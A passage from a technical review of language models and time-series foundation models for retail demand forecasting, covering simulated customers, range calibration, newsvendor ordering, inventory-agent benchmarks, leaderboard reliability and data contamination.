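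GPT-4o did about as well as five to fifteen real answers. Thirty real answers beat every language-model method in the sushi test, and twenty beat every one in the cocoa test over the wide range of costs. At low costs, simulating customers with GPT-4o beat twenty real answers, but Baek and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to round numbers. Both people and the model tend to offer amounts ending in 0 or 5, so the model's price is set at the points where demand drops. That match doesn't show that the model knows how much people like cocoa.

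### Simulated customers

To simulate individual customers, GPT-4o received a short description of each person, such as their age, sex and region, and answered in that person's place. Adding up many such answers is called silicon sampling. The individual imitations can be poor. In the sushi test, a simulated customer's ranking was about as far from the real person's ranking (0.367) as from a random other respondent's (0.369).

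Companies mostly use simulated customers to estimate purchase intent, which is how likely people say they are to buy something. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated customers with 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products from 1 to 5. In one method, the model gave a rating directly. In the other, it wrote a sentence such as "I'd probably buy it", and a text encoder measured how close that sentence was to five reference statements, one per rating, and turned the closeness into a probability for each rating.

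To score ranking, they measured the correlation between the products' simulated and real average ratings. They divided it by the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents, since a simulation can't be expected to agree with people better than people agree with each other. To score spread, they measured how closely the simulated share of each rating matched the real share, with 1 as a perfect match.

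| Method | Ranking, share of attainable correlation | Match of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number asked directly | 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, written answer converted to ratings | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer converted to ratings | 92% | 0.80 |
| Same Gemini method, no personal details in the prompt | 50% | 0.91 |

When asked directly for a rating, GPT-4o mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5, but its occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well. Gemini, when given no personal details, rated nearly everything 4 or 5, as people do, but its ratings did not separate good ideas from bad ones. A close match to people's ratings is therefore a poor guide to how well a model ranks products, and vice versa.

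The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. LightGBM, trained on half the surveys, reached only 65% on the rest, so the language model used information in the product descriptions beyond the broad product category.

### Right effects, too little variety

The number of buyers depends on how much customers differ, and customers simulated by language models differ too little. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested eleven language models on nine published experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock, bidding and forecasting. They checked whether each model showed the same effect as people and whether its answers had the same distribution as people's.

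Many models reproduced the effects. Qwen-72B, one of the best, did so in seven of the nine experiments. One experiment tested how people forecast demand from past figures. People overreact to random changes when demand is stable and underreact when it is really shifting. All eleven models showed both errors, but to different degrees. In the stable condition, people moved their forecast 59% of the way towards the latest figure, while GPT-4 moved its forecast 16% of the way.

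The distributions matched much less closely. In a stock-ordering experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while the models' orders clustered on a few values. For LLaMA-70B, this lack of variety accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four of the nine experiments.

Suppose customers would pay up to $10 on average for a new snack, with a standard deviation of $4, and the shop charges $11. About 400 in every 1,000 would buy it. If simulated customers have the same average but a standard deviation of only 50 cents, about 23 in every 1,000 would buy it, so the sales forecast would be about seventeen times too low even though the average is right.

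In an experiment where customers judge a product by how long others are willing to wait for it, no model reproduced both effects. This matters for launches because early buyers also influence later ones in the Bass model. Tuning the models' randomness settings brought their answers closer to people's more consistently than asking them to reason first. But this tuning requires human answers to compare against, and a company with a new product may have none.

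### From a ranking to a number of units

Maier and colleagues could not check their results against sales because the products were only ideas. Other recent work also uses substitutes for sales data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for extra memory and storage were 64% to 90% of the human figures. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) checks that simulated shoppers respond plausibly to prices and compares their reviews with real ratings. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) criticises this practice because agreement with a survey is weak evidence that a simulation can predict what people do.

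*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) comes closest to a check against real sales. It simulates the decisions of several customer groups and combines them into a demand model using records of real demand at different prices. The method therefore needs existing sales data, if only for other products.

Even if a language model reproduced a human survey perfectly, most of the forecasting would remain. A product stocked near four million households sells 200,000 units if 5% of them buy one, but only 80,000 if 2% do. Forecasters can't determine from an average survey rating of 4.1 instead of 3.9 which percentage is closer, or how many households will see the product.

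Simulated answers may be more useful as a supplement to a small real survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a method that combined the two, with efficiency gains of 25% to 80% in two studies where people chose between product designs. The best evidence so far favours forecasting unit sales from the sales of similar products. A yoghurt maker could take a range from the sales of its last five new flavours and use simulated customers, at most, to judge whether the next one belongs near the top or the bottom of that range.

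## Are the ranges language models give good enough to order stock by?

A yoghurt maker that expects a new flavour to sell between 80 and 120 cases a week still has to choose how many to make. The right number depends on the width of the range as well as its middle. Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When they set the order directly, they barely adjust it for the cost of a shortage or a leftover unit. They do better when they supply information about demand and a formula calculates the order.

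### From a range to an order

The newsvendor rule is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Buying one more paper gains $c_s$, the cost of being a unit short, if somebody wants it, and loses $c_l$, the cost of a leftover unit, if nobody does. If $F(q)$ is the probability that demand is at most $q$, the seller should keep adding papers until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

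$$c_s\,(1-F(q)) = c_l\,F(q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(q^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s+c_l}$$

If a shortage costs $4 a unit and a leftover unit costs $1, the best order is the 80% quantile of demand, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that quantile is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117, and the shop runs short on 20% of days. If the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 10, the shop would order 108 and run short on 34% of days.

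The table shows how much this mistake costs at different ratios. The last column compares the expected total cost of shortages and leftovers with that of the best order.

| Cost of a shortage, if a leftover costs $1 | Ratio | Best order | Order with the range half as wide | Days short | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 50% instead of 50% | None |
| $4 | 0.80 | 117 | 108 | 34% instead of 20% | 10% |
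| $19 | 0.95 | 133 | 116 | 21% instead of 5% | 52% |

A range that is too narrow does no harm when ordering one unit too many costs as much as ordering one too few, because the best order is then the median. It does the most harm for products that a shop badly wants to keep in stock.

The shop should therefore check the quantile it orders by. The foundation-model paper *$t_0$* (2026) points out that an 80% range can contain 80% of outcomes even when both of its ends are too low. A calibrated quantile is not enough either. A shop that always ordered the 80% quantile of all its past sales would run short about one day in five, as intended, but most of those days might be Saturdays, while stock piled up on Mondays.

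### How often outcomes fall inside the stated range

For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) wrote 1,000 questions from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025, and asked 11 language models to answer with 90% ranges. The models could search older articles first. Many other tests of language models' confidence use yes-or-no events, for which the model states a single probability.

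No model's ranges contained 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. If errors follow a bell curve, Gemini's ranges imply a standard deviation about a quarter too small, and DeepSeek's imply one nearly half too small, which is close to the error made by the forecaster in the example who ordered 108.

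Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide and still missed 32% of the answers. The models widened their ranges on questions where their estimates were less accurate, but not by enough. Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The ranges may therefore be less reliable for a chain's annual volumes than for daily sales of one item in one store.

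When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, coverage fell further below the target at each step. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports a similar pattern on rough estimation problems, where coverage often levelled off well below the target as the stated confidence rose. This is a problem for retailers because a range that is too narrow costs them the most when the target is high.

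Sales forecasts differ from these news questions because the prompt can include hundreds of past values, from which a language model could estimate the usual spread. Its ranges for sales might therefore be better than its ranges for news questions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by asking language models for ranges on a shop's sales and counting how often sales fell inside them. The H&M test of LLM-SAA used sales, but it scored the cost of the orders, not the coverage of the ranges.

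The closest evidence on real demand comes from *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, which scored its simulated buyers on held-out demand records. Their CRPS, where lower is better, was 1.00, or 0.94 after a correction fitted to the data, compared with 1.19 for a bell curve. The mean absolute errors were much closer together, at 1.44, 1.38 and 1.46 respectively, so most of the gain came from a better range. A model that used only numerical encodings of text, without the language model's purchase probabilities, had a CRPS of 0.99, so the probabilities improved the score only after the correction.

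### Ways of asking

Language models' ranges contain the right answer more often when the prompt states how certain the range should be. When Qin and Andriushchenko left this out, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 67%. More reasoning also helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

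Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and use the spread of the answers as the range, as LLMTime does with about twenty samples. Twenty samples give a poor estimate of a 95% quantile, because it depends on the one or two highest values. The answers may also hardly vary. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) repeatedly asked Llama 3.3 to name one travel destination, and at a low randomness setting it named the same place every time. When asked once for a list of destinations with probabilities, it named 34 or 35. This test involved choosing places rather than forecasting quantities, but the simulated shoppers in the previous section also varied too little.

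A method that takes less computation reads the distribution from the model's internal state. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports about 91% coverage for 90% ranges produced this way. These ranges are meant to capture the spread of the numbers the language model itself would write, so the result doesn't show whether those numbers are spread widely enough to match real outcomes.

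Asking for many quantiles at once can produce badly formatted answers, as it did in WhatIf-Bench. A sensible default is probably to ask for only the quantile the order needs and to state its probability, but nobody seems to have compared the methods on sales data.

### Ranges from numerical models

Foundation models produce quantiles as part of their normal output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five foundation models were consistently better calibrated than two baseline models, with no general tendency towards ranges that were too narrow or too wide. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 foundation models on 55 data sets. Averaged over nine quantile levels, the share of outcomes below each quantile differed from the stated share by about 5 percentage points for Chronos-Bolt, 6 for Chronos-2,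 7 for TimesFM 2.5 and 15 for Sundial.

Those averages understate the error because errors on different days can cancel. A model's 90% quantile that is too low for tomorrow and too high for next week can look correct on average. When the study scored each day ahead separately, the average error was 40% higher.

Results on simulated data are mixed. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on nine kinds of artificial series. The classical methods' 80% ranges were too narrow with 24 past values but wide enough with 96 or more. After a sudden change of level, they became far too wide, covering 97% or more of actual values, while TimesFM-3's ranges covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. No method was reliable on all nine kinds. In *ISOMORPH* (2026), which simulates a supply chain, Chronos's ranges for demand got worse the further ahead it forecast.

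Ranges from boosted trees such as XGBoost need particular care. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which uses energy data, XGBoost's 80% ranges typically covered the actual value 49 percentage points less often than they should have. The table shows these results beside Iyer and Dabbeeru's retail figures.

| Forecaster | Data | Outcomes inside the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Artificial series | 80–83% |
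| Moirai | Simulated demand | 80–84% |
| TimesFM | Simulated demand | 76–80% |
| Chronos | Simulated demand | 63–70% |
| Sundial | 55 real data sets | 40% |
| XGBoost | Energy | About 31% |
| Average of tuned models, ranges from past errors | Retail, single items in single stores | 79% |
| Average of tuned models, ranges from past errors | Retail, store totals | 66% |

The numbers come from different data, so they are not a basis for ranking the methods or for direct comparison with the language models' results on news questions. The benchmarks covered earlier don't allow a clean comparison by pinball loss or CRPS either, because their language models gave single-number forecasts or had extra information.

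### Repairing a range with past errors

Conformal prediction corrects a range by checking how wrong earlier ranges were. It works with any forecaster, including a language model. To correct a quantile forecast at level $\tau$, a shop does the following:

1. Collect $n$ past forecasts that played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, subtract the quantile forecast from actual demand.
3. Sort these gaps and take the one at position $\tau(n+1)$, rounded up.
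4. Add that gap to the next quantile forecast.

A shop can use past errors to correct the forecaster who ordered 108 when the best order was 117. For each of 19 past weeks, it subtracts the quantile forecast from actual demand. At a level of 80%, it then adds the 16th smallest of these gaps to the new forecast. If that gap is 9 units, the order rises from 108 to 117. If the coming week resembles the past ones, demand will stay at or below the corrected quantile at least 80% of the time.

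Higher targets need longer records. At 95%, the same 19 weeks give the 19th-smallest gap, which is the largest, so one unusual week can determine how much the shop orders. At 98%, the shop needs at least 49 weeks of records.

*LLMs are Overconfident* describes using a conformal method to raise the coverage of language models' ranges to the stated level. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested a related correction on foundation models. This correction relabels the quantiles, so if outcomes fell below the 90% quantile only 80% of the time, it becomes the 80% quantile. On daily road traffic in Seattle, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% ranges from 77% to 91%. Across all models and data sets, it cut the average calibration error by 37%.

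The cut was 67% when the study drew the correction data at random from the whole period instead of from the earliest part. The smaller figure is the relevant one because a shop has only past data to work with, and the difference between the two reflects how much errors change over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) shows the same problem with daily bike rentals, where foundation models' errors grow and shrink from one period to another.

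One response is adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its target after every outcome. If the goal is to avoid shortages on 80% of days and the step size is small, it might raise the target by 0.8 points after each shortage and lower it by 0.2 points after each day without one, so the target settles only when shortages happen one day in five. But it adjusts only after the outcome, which is too late for a promotion that starts tomorrow.

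A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for the cases that matter. When Moirai forecast high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Adding the same adjustment to every forecast does not fix this, because low forecasts had the opposite error. A grocer could have a similar problem if the ranges were too high for promoted items and too low for the rest. Separate corrections for each group would help, but each would be based on fewer past errors. A new product has no past errors, so its correction would have to come from earlier launches.

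The method fails if the item sometimes sells out and the shop uses sales in place of demand. Suppose the shop stocks 108 units every week. Sales can never exceed 108, so the gap is zero in the 34% of weeks when the item sells out and negative in the others. The 80% correction is then zero, and the shop keeps ordering 108. To avoid this, the shop has to estimate the missing demand or leave out the weeks with stockouts, which are the weeks with the highest demand.

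### Orders chosen by a language model

Even with a correct range, the order still has to be calculated, and language models can do this poorly. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B played the newsvendor game over many rounds. Like people, all three ordered too little when shortages were expensive and too much when they were cheap. GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the optimum than people's, while GPT-4o's were nearly optimal. The models also adjusted their orders toward the latest demand figure more than people do, and the errors persisted even when the prompt contained the correct formula.

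An order that stays too close to average demand looks the same as an order based on a range that is too narrow. At a ratio of 0.8, either mistake could lead to an order of 108 instead of 117. To tell them apart, a retailer needs to ask the model for the quantile separately. Liu and colleagues attribute the bias toward average demand to the models' architecture, but experiments on three old models that differ in many ways cannot establish that.

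*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, InventoryBench, with 720 cases that use artificial demand and 600 that use H&M sales. Each case starts with only five past demand values and runs for about a year of weekly orders. In some cases deliveries arrive at once, and in others they take four weeks. In a third of cases, deliveries take one to three weeks or never arrive, and nobody tells the buyer which orders are lost.

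The formula estimates the mean and standard deviation of demand and uses them with the cost ratio to set a target stock level. It then orders the difference, up to a cap. The score is the profit as a share of what the shop would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | All cases | Reliable deliveries, artificial demand | Reliable deliveries, H&M | Unreliable deliveries |
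|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Language model estimates demand, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Formula suggests, language model orders | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

When deliveries were reliable, the best method was to have the language model estimate demand and the formula set the order. The model was good at detecting shifts in demand and seasonal patterns, such as swimwear selling in summer. On steady demand it mistook noise for patterns, and alone it scored 0.653 against the formula's 0.802. Having the model place the order helped when deliveries went missing, because this formula could not detect the missing deliveries. The gains also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the best combination scored 0.461, barely above the formula.

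To check whether orders responded to costs, Baek and colleagues also measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over, which should rise as shortages become more expensive.

| Method | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.80 | Ratio 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Language model estimates demand, formula orders | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Formula suggests, language model orders | 67% | 71% | 74% |
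| Language model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Delivery delays stop any method from matching the ratios exactly, but the language model on its own held almost the same stock whether a shortage cost as much as a leftover unit or 19 times as much. It overstocked, while the models in the newsvendor game anchored their orders on average demand. In both studies, orders changed too little when the costs changed.

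Having a person make the final decision also helped in a classroom experiment where 69 participants played three H&M cases. Participants scored 0.466 on average with the formula's suggestion and 0.534 when they also saw the language model's suggestion and its reasons. The formula and the language model scored 0.482 without a person. When the model ordered by itself, with occasional written guidance from the participant, the score was only 0.464. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a planner does better making the final decision than supervising from a distance.

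### Buying forecasts only when they help

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested a related skill, deciding whether a better forecast is worth paying for. In 1,251 cases, an agent had to set capacity for electricity supply or London's hire bikes. It could use free historical methods or spend credits on foundation models, and the same program turned every forecast into a capacity plan.

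GPT-6 Astra's plans had a loss of 0.3044 and used 2.6% as many credits as always buying the Chronos-2 forecast, which had a loss of 0.3050. The best free method, based on past demand at the same hour, had a loss of 0.3165. Perfect knowledge of demand would still leave a loss of 0.2676 because capacity can change only in steps, so Astra removed about a quarter of the free method's avoidable loss. On a repeat of 100 cases, Astra's lead over the best fixed policy was too small to rule out chance.

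Smaller models did worse than the free method. None of the eight local setups gained significantly from access to foundation models, and two did significantly worse with that access. In one case, a local setup spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day it was planning for.

### Using the language model to design the rule

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, took the language model out of weekly ordering altogether. The team, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash only while building the system. It had two jobs:

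- For each H&M product, it read the description and drew a 52-week seasonal curve. The system tracks forecasts with the full curve, half of it and none of it, and gives more weight to whichever has fitted recent demand best. A wrong curve therefore loses influence.
- For unreliable deliveries, it proposed ordering rules, and the team kept those that scored well on separately generated cases. Only one of 52 proposals contributed to the final system.

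SabreAgent scored 0.631 on InventoryBench, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, and led in all six groups of cases. Most of that gain came from a better formula, as the system scored 0.618 without the language model's two contributions, seasonal curves and a new ordering rule. Adding both raised the score by 0.014. The seasonal curves added 0.018 on the H&M cases, and the ordering rule added 0.023 where deliveries were unreliable. Building the system took 674 calls to the language model, whereas one call per order would take 64,200.

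A fixed stock level for each case, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.589 and beat all ten published methods, nine of which used a language model. The original formula was therefore a weak baseline, and much of the language models' earlier improvement over it came from compensating for its faults. Letting DeepSeek adjust SabreAgent's orders week by week in 124 cases made the results slightly worse wherever deliveries were reliable, and clearly better only on H&M products with unreliable deliveries.

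The score may overstate what a shop would gain. The team twice used overall results from the test cases to guide development, although it chose the final settings on other data. The formula also relies on the benchmark's simple costs, which include no charge for placing an order and no markdown on unsold stock. The simulated shop's data include full demand even when its shelves are empty, which avoids the stockout problem that makes a correction based on past sales fail.

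## Which benchmarks measure forecasting skill, and can their scores be trusted?

Businesses that compare forecasting models often start with public leaderboards, which rank models on either continuing a series of numbers or giving probabilities for world events. Both kinds can separate good models from poor ones, but retail makes up a small part of each. On the series leaderboards, the top models' scores are also too close for the data to distinguish between them.

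### Continuing a series

In GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a model receives the past values of many series and forecasts later values that the organisers already hold. All three compare its errors with those of a seasonal naive forecast, and none includes human forecasters. The *fev-bench* paper (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) counts the retail data sets in each benchmark. The leaders in the table come from *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* by Sikder and Pillutla (2026), who examined the leaderboards between September and November 2026.

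| Benchmark | Tasks | Retail data sets | Ranking rule | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 4 of 55 | Average rank | Ten systems that choose or blend several forecasters |
| fev-bench | 100 | 20 of 96 | Win rate, with a skill score | ChakraTS, TimesFM-3 and Timestral, in second to fourth place |
| TIME | 98 | 6 of 50 | Error relative to seasonal naive | Timestral, in third place |

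Among single pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, *t0* lists TimesFM-3 and Granite-PatchTST-FM as the two most accurate.

For a retailer, fev-bench is the most useful of the three. It has the most retail data, and 46 of its tasks include extra inputs, such as the prices and promotions that come with M5 and Rossmann, which earlier collections dropped. On the 42 tasks whose inputs change over time, those inputs raised Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%. GIFT-Eval and TIME mostly test forecasts from past values alone.

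The average over all 100 tasks in fev-bench can still mislead a retailer, because four-fifths of the data sets come from outside retail. On that average, point forecasts from Chronos-2, a foundation model, had 35.5% less error than seasonal naive's, compared with 23.7% less for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and 16.4% less for a blend of classical methods. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's retail tests, however, heavily tuned boosted trees usually beat the foundation models.

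A forecast can also score well when a shop couldn't use it. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *It's TIME* that models often forecast nearly flat lines when a series varies a lot, and that such lines can score well. In one example, TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 but missed every distinctive spike, and spikes in sales data often come from promotions.

### How small a difference a leaderboard can detect

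GIFT-Eval ranks 128 entries in strict order. Sikder and Pillutla calculated that two entries must differ by at least 6.8 places in average rank for a standard test to detect the gap 80% of the time. Neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.91 places apart. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the test detected no difference between any top-ten entry and its neighbour.

The benchmark has too little independent data to be more precise. Its 97 tasks come from only 28 data sets, and results on tasks from the same data set tend to rise and fall together. Precision improves with the square root of the number of data sets, so the organisers would need about 48 times as many to detect the typical gap. On fev-bench and TIME, the smallest detectable difference was 3.6 and 11 times the typical gap, respectively.

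A model's average rank also depends on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three data sets and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two new models enter, and they finish behind both on the first two data sets but between B and A on the third. A falls from second to fourth on the third data set, so its average rank becomes 2.00. B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed.

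In one week of September 2026, three submissions from unrelated organisations reversed the order of three leading GIFT-Eval entries that nobody had rerun. Sikder and Pillutla counted 43 such reversals between pairs of top-ten entries across the history of four leaderboards.

Ranking by error relative to seasonal naive avoids the problem. Ranked this way, 17 entries on GIFT-Eval, counting the leader, are statistically tied for first, and TimesFM-3 is one of them. A retailer can download TimesFM-3, while nine of the top ten systems come without code to reproduce their results.

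Undisclosed settings can change a model's score by more than the gap between top-ranked models. Sikder and Pillutla reran four models with 512 past values instead of the longer histories in GIFT-Eval's reference code. The errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto both rose by 15.3%, more than the 11.8% spread across the top ten. In daily sales data, 512 values often include only one Christmas.

### Giving probabilities for events

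Event benchmarks use questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The usual score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For $N$ questions with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a rival shop will open by June, the score is 0.04 if it opens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

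The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 24 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 24% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.182. Another says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.104.

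The main event benchmarks get their questions in different ways:

- **ForecastBench**, by Karger and co-authors, draws on prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data series. Forecasters answer before the outcome is known. It adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.
- **Prophet Arena** uses live prediction-market questions and measures both calibration and the profit from betting on the forecasts.
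- **FutureX** adds new questions daily and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Xu and colleagues note that fabricated web pages can mislead models that search for live information.
- **Metaculus** is a website where people forecast public questions, and researchers have entered language models in its tournaments.

None of the four focuses on shop sales.

### How close models are to expert forecasters

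Language models forecast poorly in early tests. In a 2023 Metaculus tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the first ForecastBench scores, from 2024, where lower is better: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.136 for the best models. A forecaster who always gave 69% to what actually happened would score 0.096, and one who always gave it 63% would score 0.136. The models reached 0.122 when the prompt included the crowd's forecast on market questions, but they could do that partly by copying it.

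Combining forecasts has closed much of the gap. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve language models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. Xu and colleagues cite a system by Alur and co-authors that matched superforecasters. The system splits a question into parts, searches for evidence on each, reconciles the answers and then corrects the final probability. Its result doesn't show how accurate a retailer's forecasts would be with a single prompt.

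*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares the betting market with forecasts of all 104 matches by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Each model could search the web, but none had a better Brier score than the market. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so averaging them would probably have added little. Depending on the model, between 12% and 100% of forecasts cited the market. One tournament is a small sample, and football odds are hard to beat because they already reflect a great deal of information.

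The evidence on calibration is mixed. Xu and colleagues report that leading models overstate probabilities on prediction markets and that longer reasoning can make this worse. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the Prophet Arena team found "impressive calibration" and a weakness in recalling relevant events. The two findings come from different models and questions, so a retailer could not use either to correct its own forecasts.

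### From events to quantities

ForecastBench's data-series questions are the event forecasts closest to demand forecasting. Each is a yes-or-no question about a series, such as whether a figure will be higher on a certain date than it is now. A good score on one such question shows only part of what a shop needs to know.

In the earlier newsvendor example, one forecaster knows the true spread of demand and another gives a range half as wide. Asked whether demand will exceed 100, the average, both say 50% and get the same score. Asked whether it will exceed 117, the first says 20% and the second says 4%, and their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.18. The scores differ by only about 0.02, although the same mistake made ordering 10% more expensive at a cost ratio of 0.8.

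A benchmark could turn its event questions into a test of quantity forecasts by asking about a wide range of thresholds for the same series, because adding up the Brier scores over every possible threshold gives the CRPS.

The results so far give little reason to assume that skill at forecasting events carries over to everyday sales. Much of event forecasting consists of finding and weighing news, which is little help in predicting how much milk a shop will sell on an ordinary day. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the World Cup forecasters, did worse than the seasonal naive baseline in GIFT-Eval-CTX when it had only past values, though it led WhatIf-Bench, where the prompt supplied the future inputs.

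### Two ways the answers leak

M5 shows how a test on published data can give unreliable scores. Its final 28 days fall in May and June 2016, and anyone can download Walmart's sales for those days.

One leak is contamination, where the model's training data contains the answers. Many foundation models were pretrained on M5, according to the AME-TS team. Related series can also reveal the answers. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bus passenger numbers that then forecasts metro passengers for the same dates. Similarly, a model trained on one Walmart store's sales for the 2016 Memorial Day weekend could forecast another store's sales that weekend more accurately.

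Later information can also leak in through the inputs. If a tester asks an agent with web search to forecast M5 sales as if it were 22 May 2016, the agent could find the competition files and copy the answers. It could also find a July article about that summer's bestsellers or look up the actual weather. Such an agent could score very well on M5 without being any better at forecasting next month's sales.

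Contamination is common but hard to measure. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 data sets with the documented training sources of six foundation models. The overlap was 9% for TimesFM 2.0, 14% for Chronos and 96% for the first version of Moirai. Some of the data sets were meant for pretraining rather than testing, so the highest figures overstate the overlap with benchmark tests. On fev-bench, developers reported overlap with 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2.

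Shchur and colleagues replace a model's scores on tasks it trained on with those of Chronos-Bolt. This safeguard relies on developers reporting their training data honestly. When the researchers instead dropped ten affected tasks and left out Moirai-2.0, the other models' ranking did not change.

Testers cannot yet reliably detect contamination from a model's behaviour. A low error does not prove contamination, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. Li and colleagues instead trained each model briefly on a data set and checked whether it improved unusually fast with little change to its weights. Their best detector scored 0.125 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

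### How much a leak helps

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of contamination using daily rainfall records. They matched 299 stretches of these records, value by value, to the files used to train Chronos, and compared them with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in those files. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage on the records in the training files was at most 5.2% of the model's loss, the error measure used in its training.

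They then added copies of series to the training data of several models. The benefit became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no detectable benefit even after 320. In normal pretraining, Chronos would have seen each day of the rainfall records about once, which probably explains the small effect. A popular data set such as M5 may appear in several public archives, so a model could see it more often.

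Other experiments found larger effects. In one described by Yang and colleagues, the GIFT-Eval team retrained Moirai without the benchmark's training data. The original model scored better than the retrained one on most of the affected data sets, especially at long horizons. In another, training a small neural network on related series from the same dates changed its error by about 12%, roughly the spread among GIFT-Eval's top ten.

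The choice of score can completely hide a leak. About 73% of days in the rainfall data were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. MASE was identical for small and large Chronos models on at least 97% of the stretches, although their training loss differed. Sales of slow-selling products also contain many zeros, so MASE scores could hide both memorised sales and real improvements.

These experiments used foundation models. A tester could check a language model for memorisation by asking for the M5 sales of one item on one test day without giving it any sales history. Exact answers to several such questions would be strong evidence of memorisation, but wrong answers would not rule it out, because the model might still remember that the item sold well that summer. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is not enough. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* cites evidence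 that language models fail to "simulate ignorance" of events from before their knowledge cutoff.

### Forecasting before the answers exist

The most reliable remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes happen. TS-Arena does this for electricity prices, demand and generation. In each round, it sends every model the latest data, accepts forecasts only until the next value is due, and scores them as the actual values arrive. It also saves the data as it stood in each round, since providers sometimes correct figures later. *Impermanent* (2026) uses a similar method for activity on the software site GitHub.

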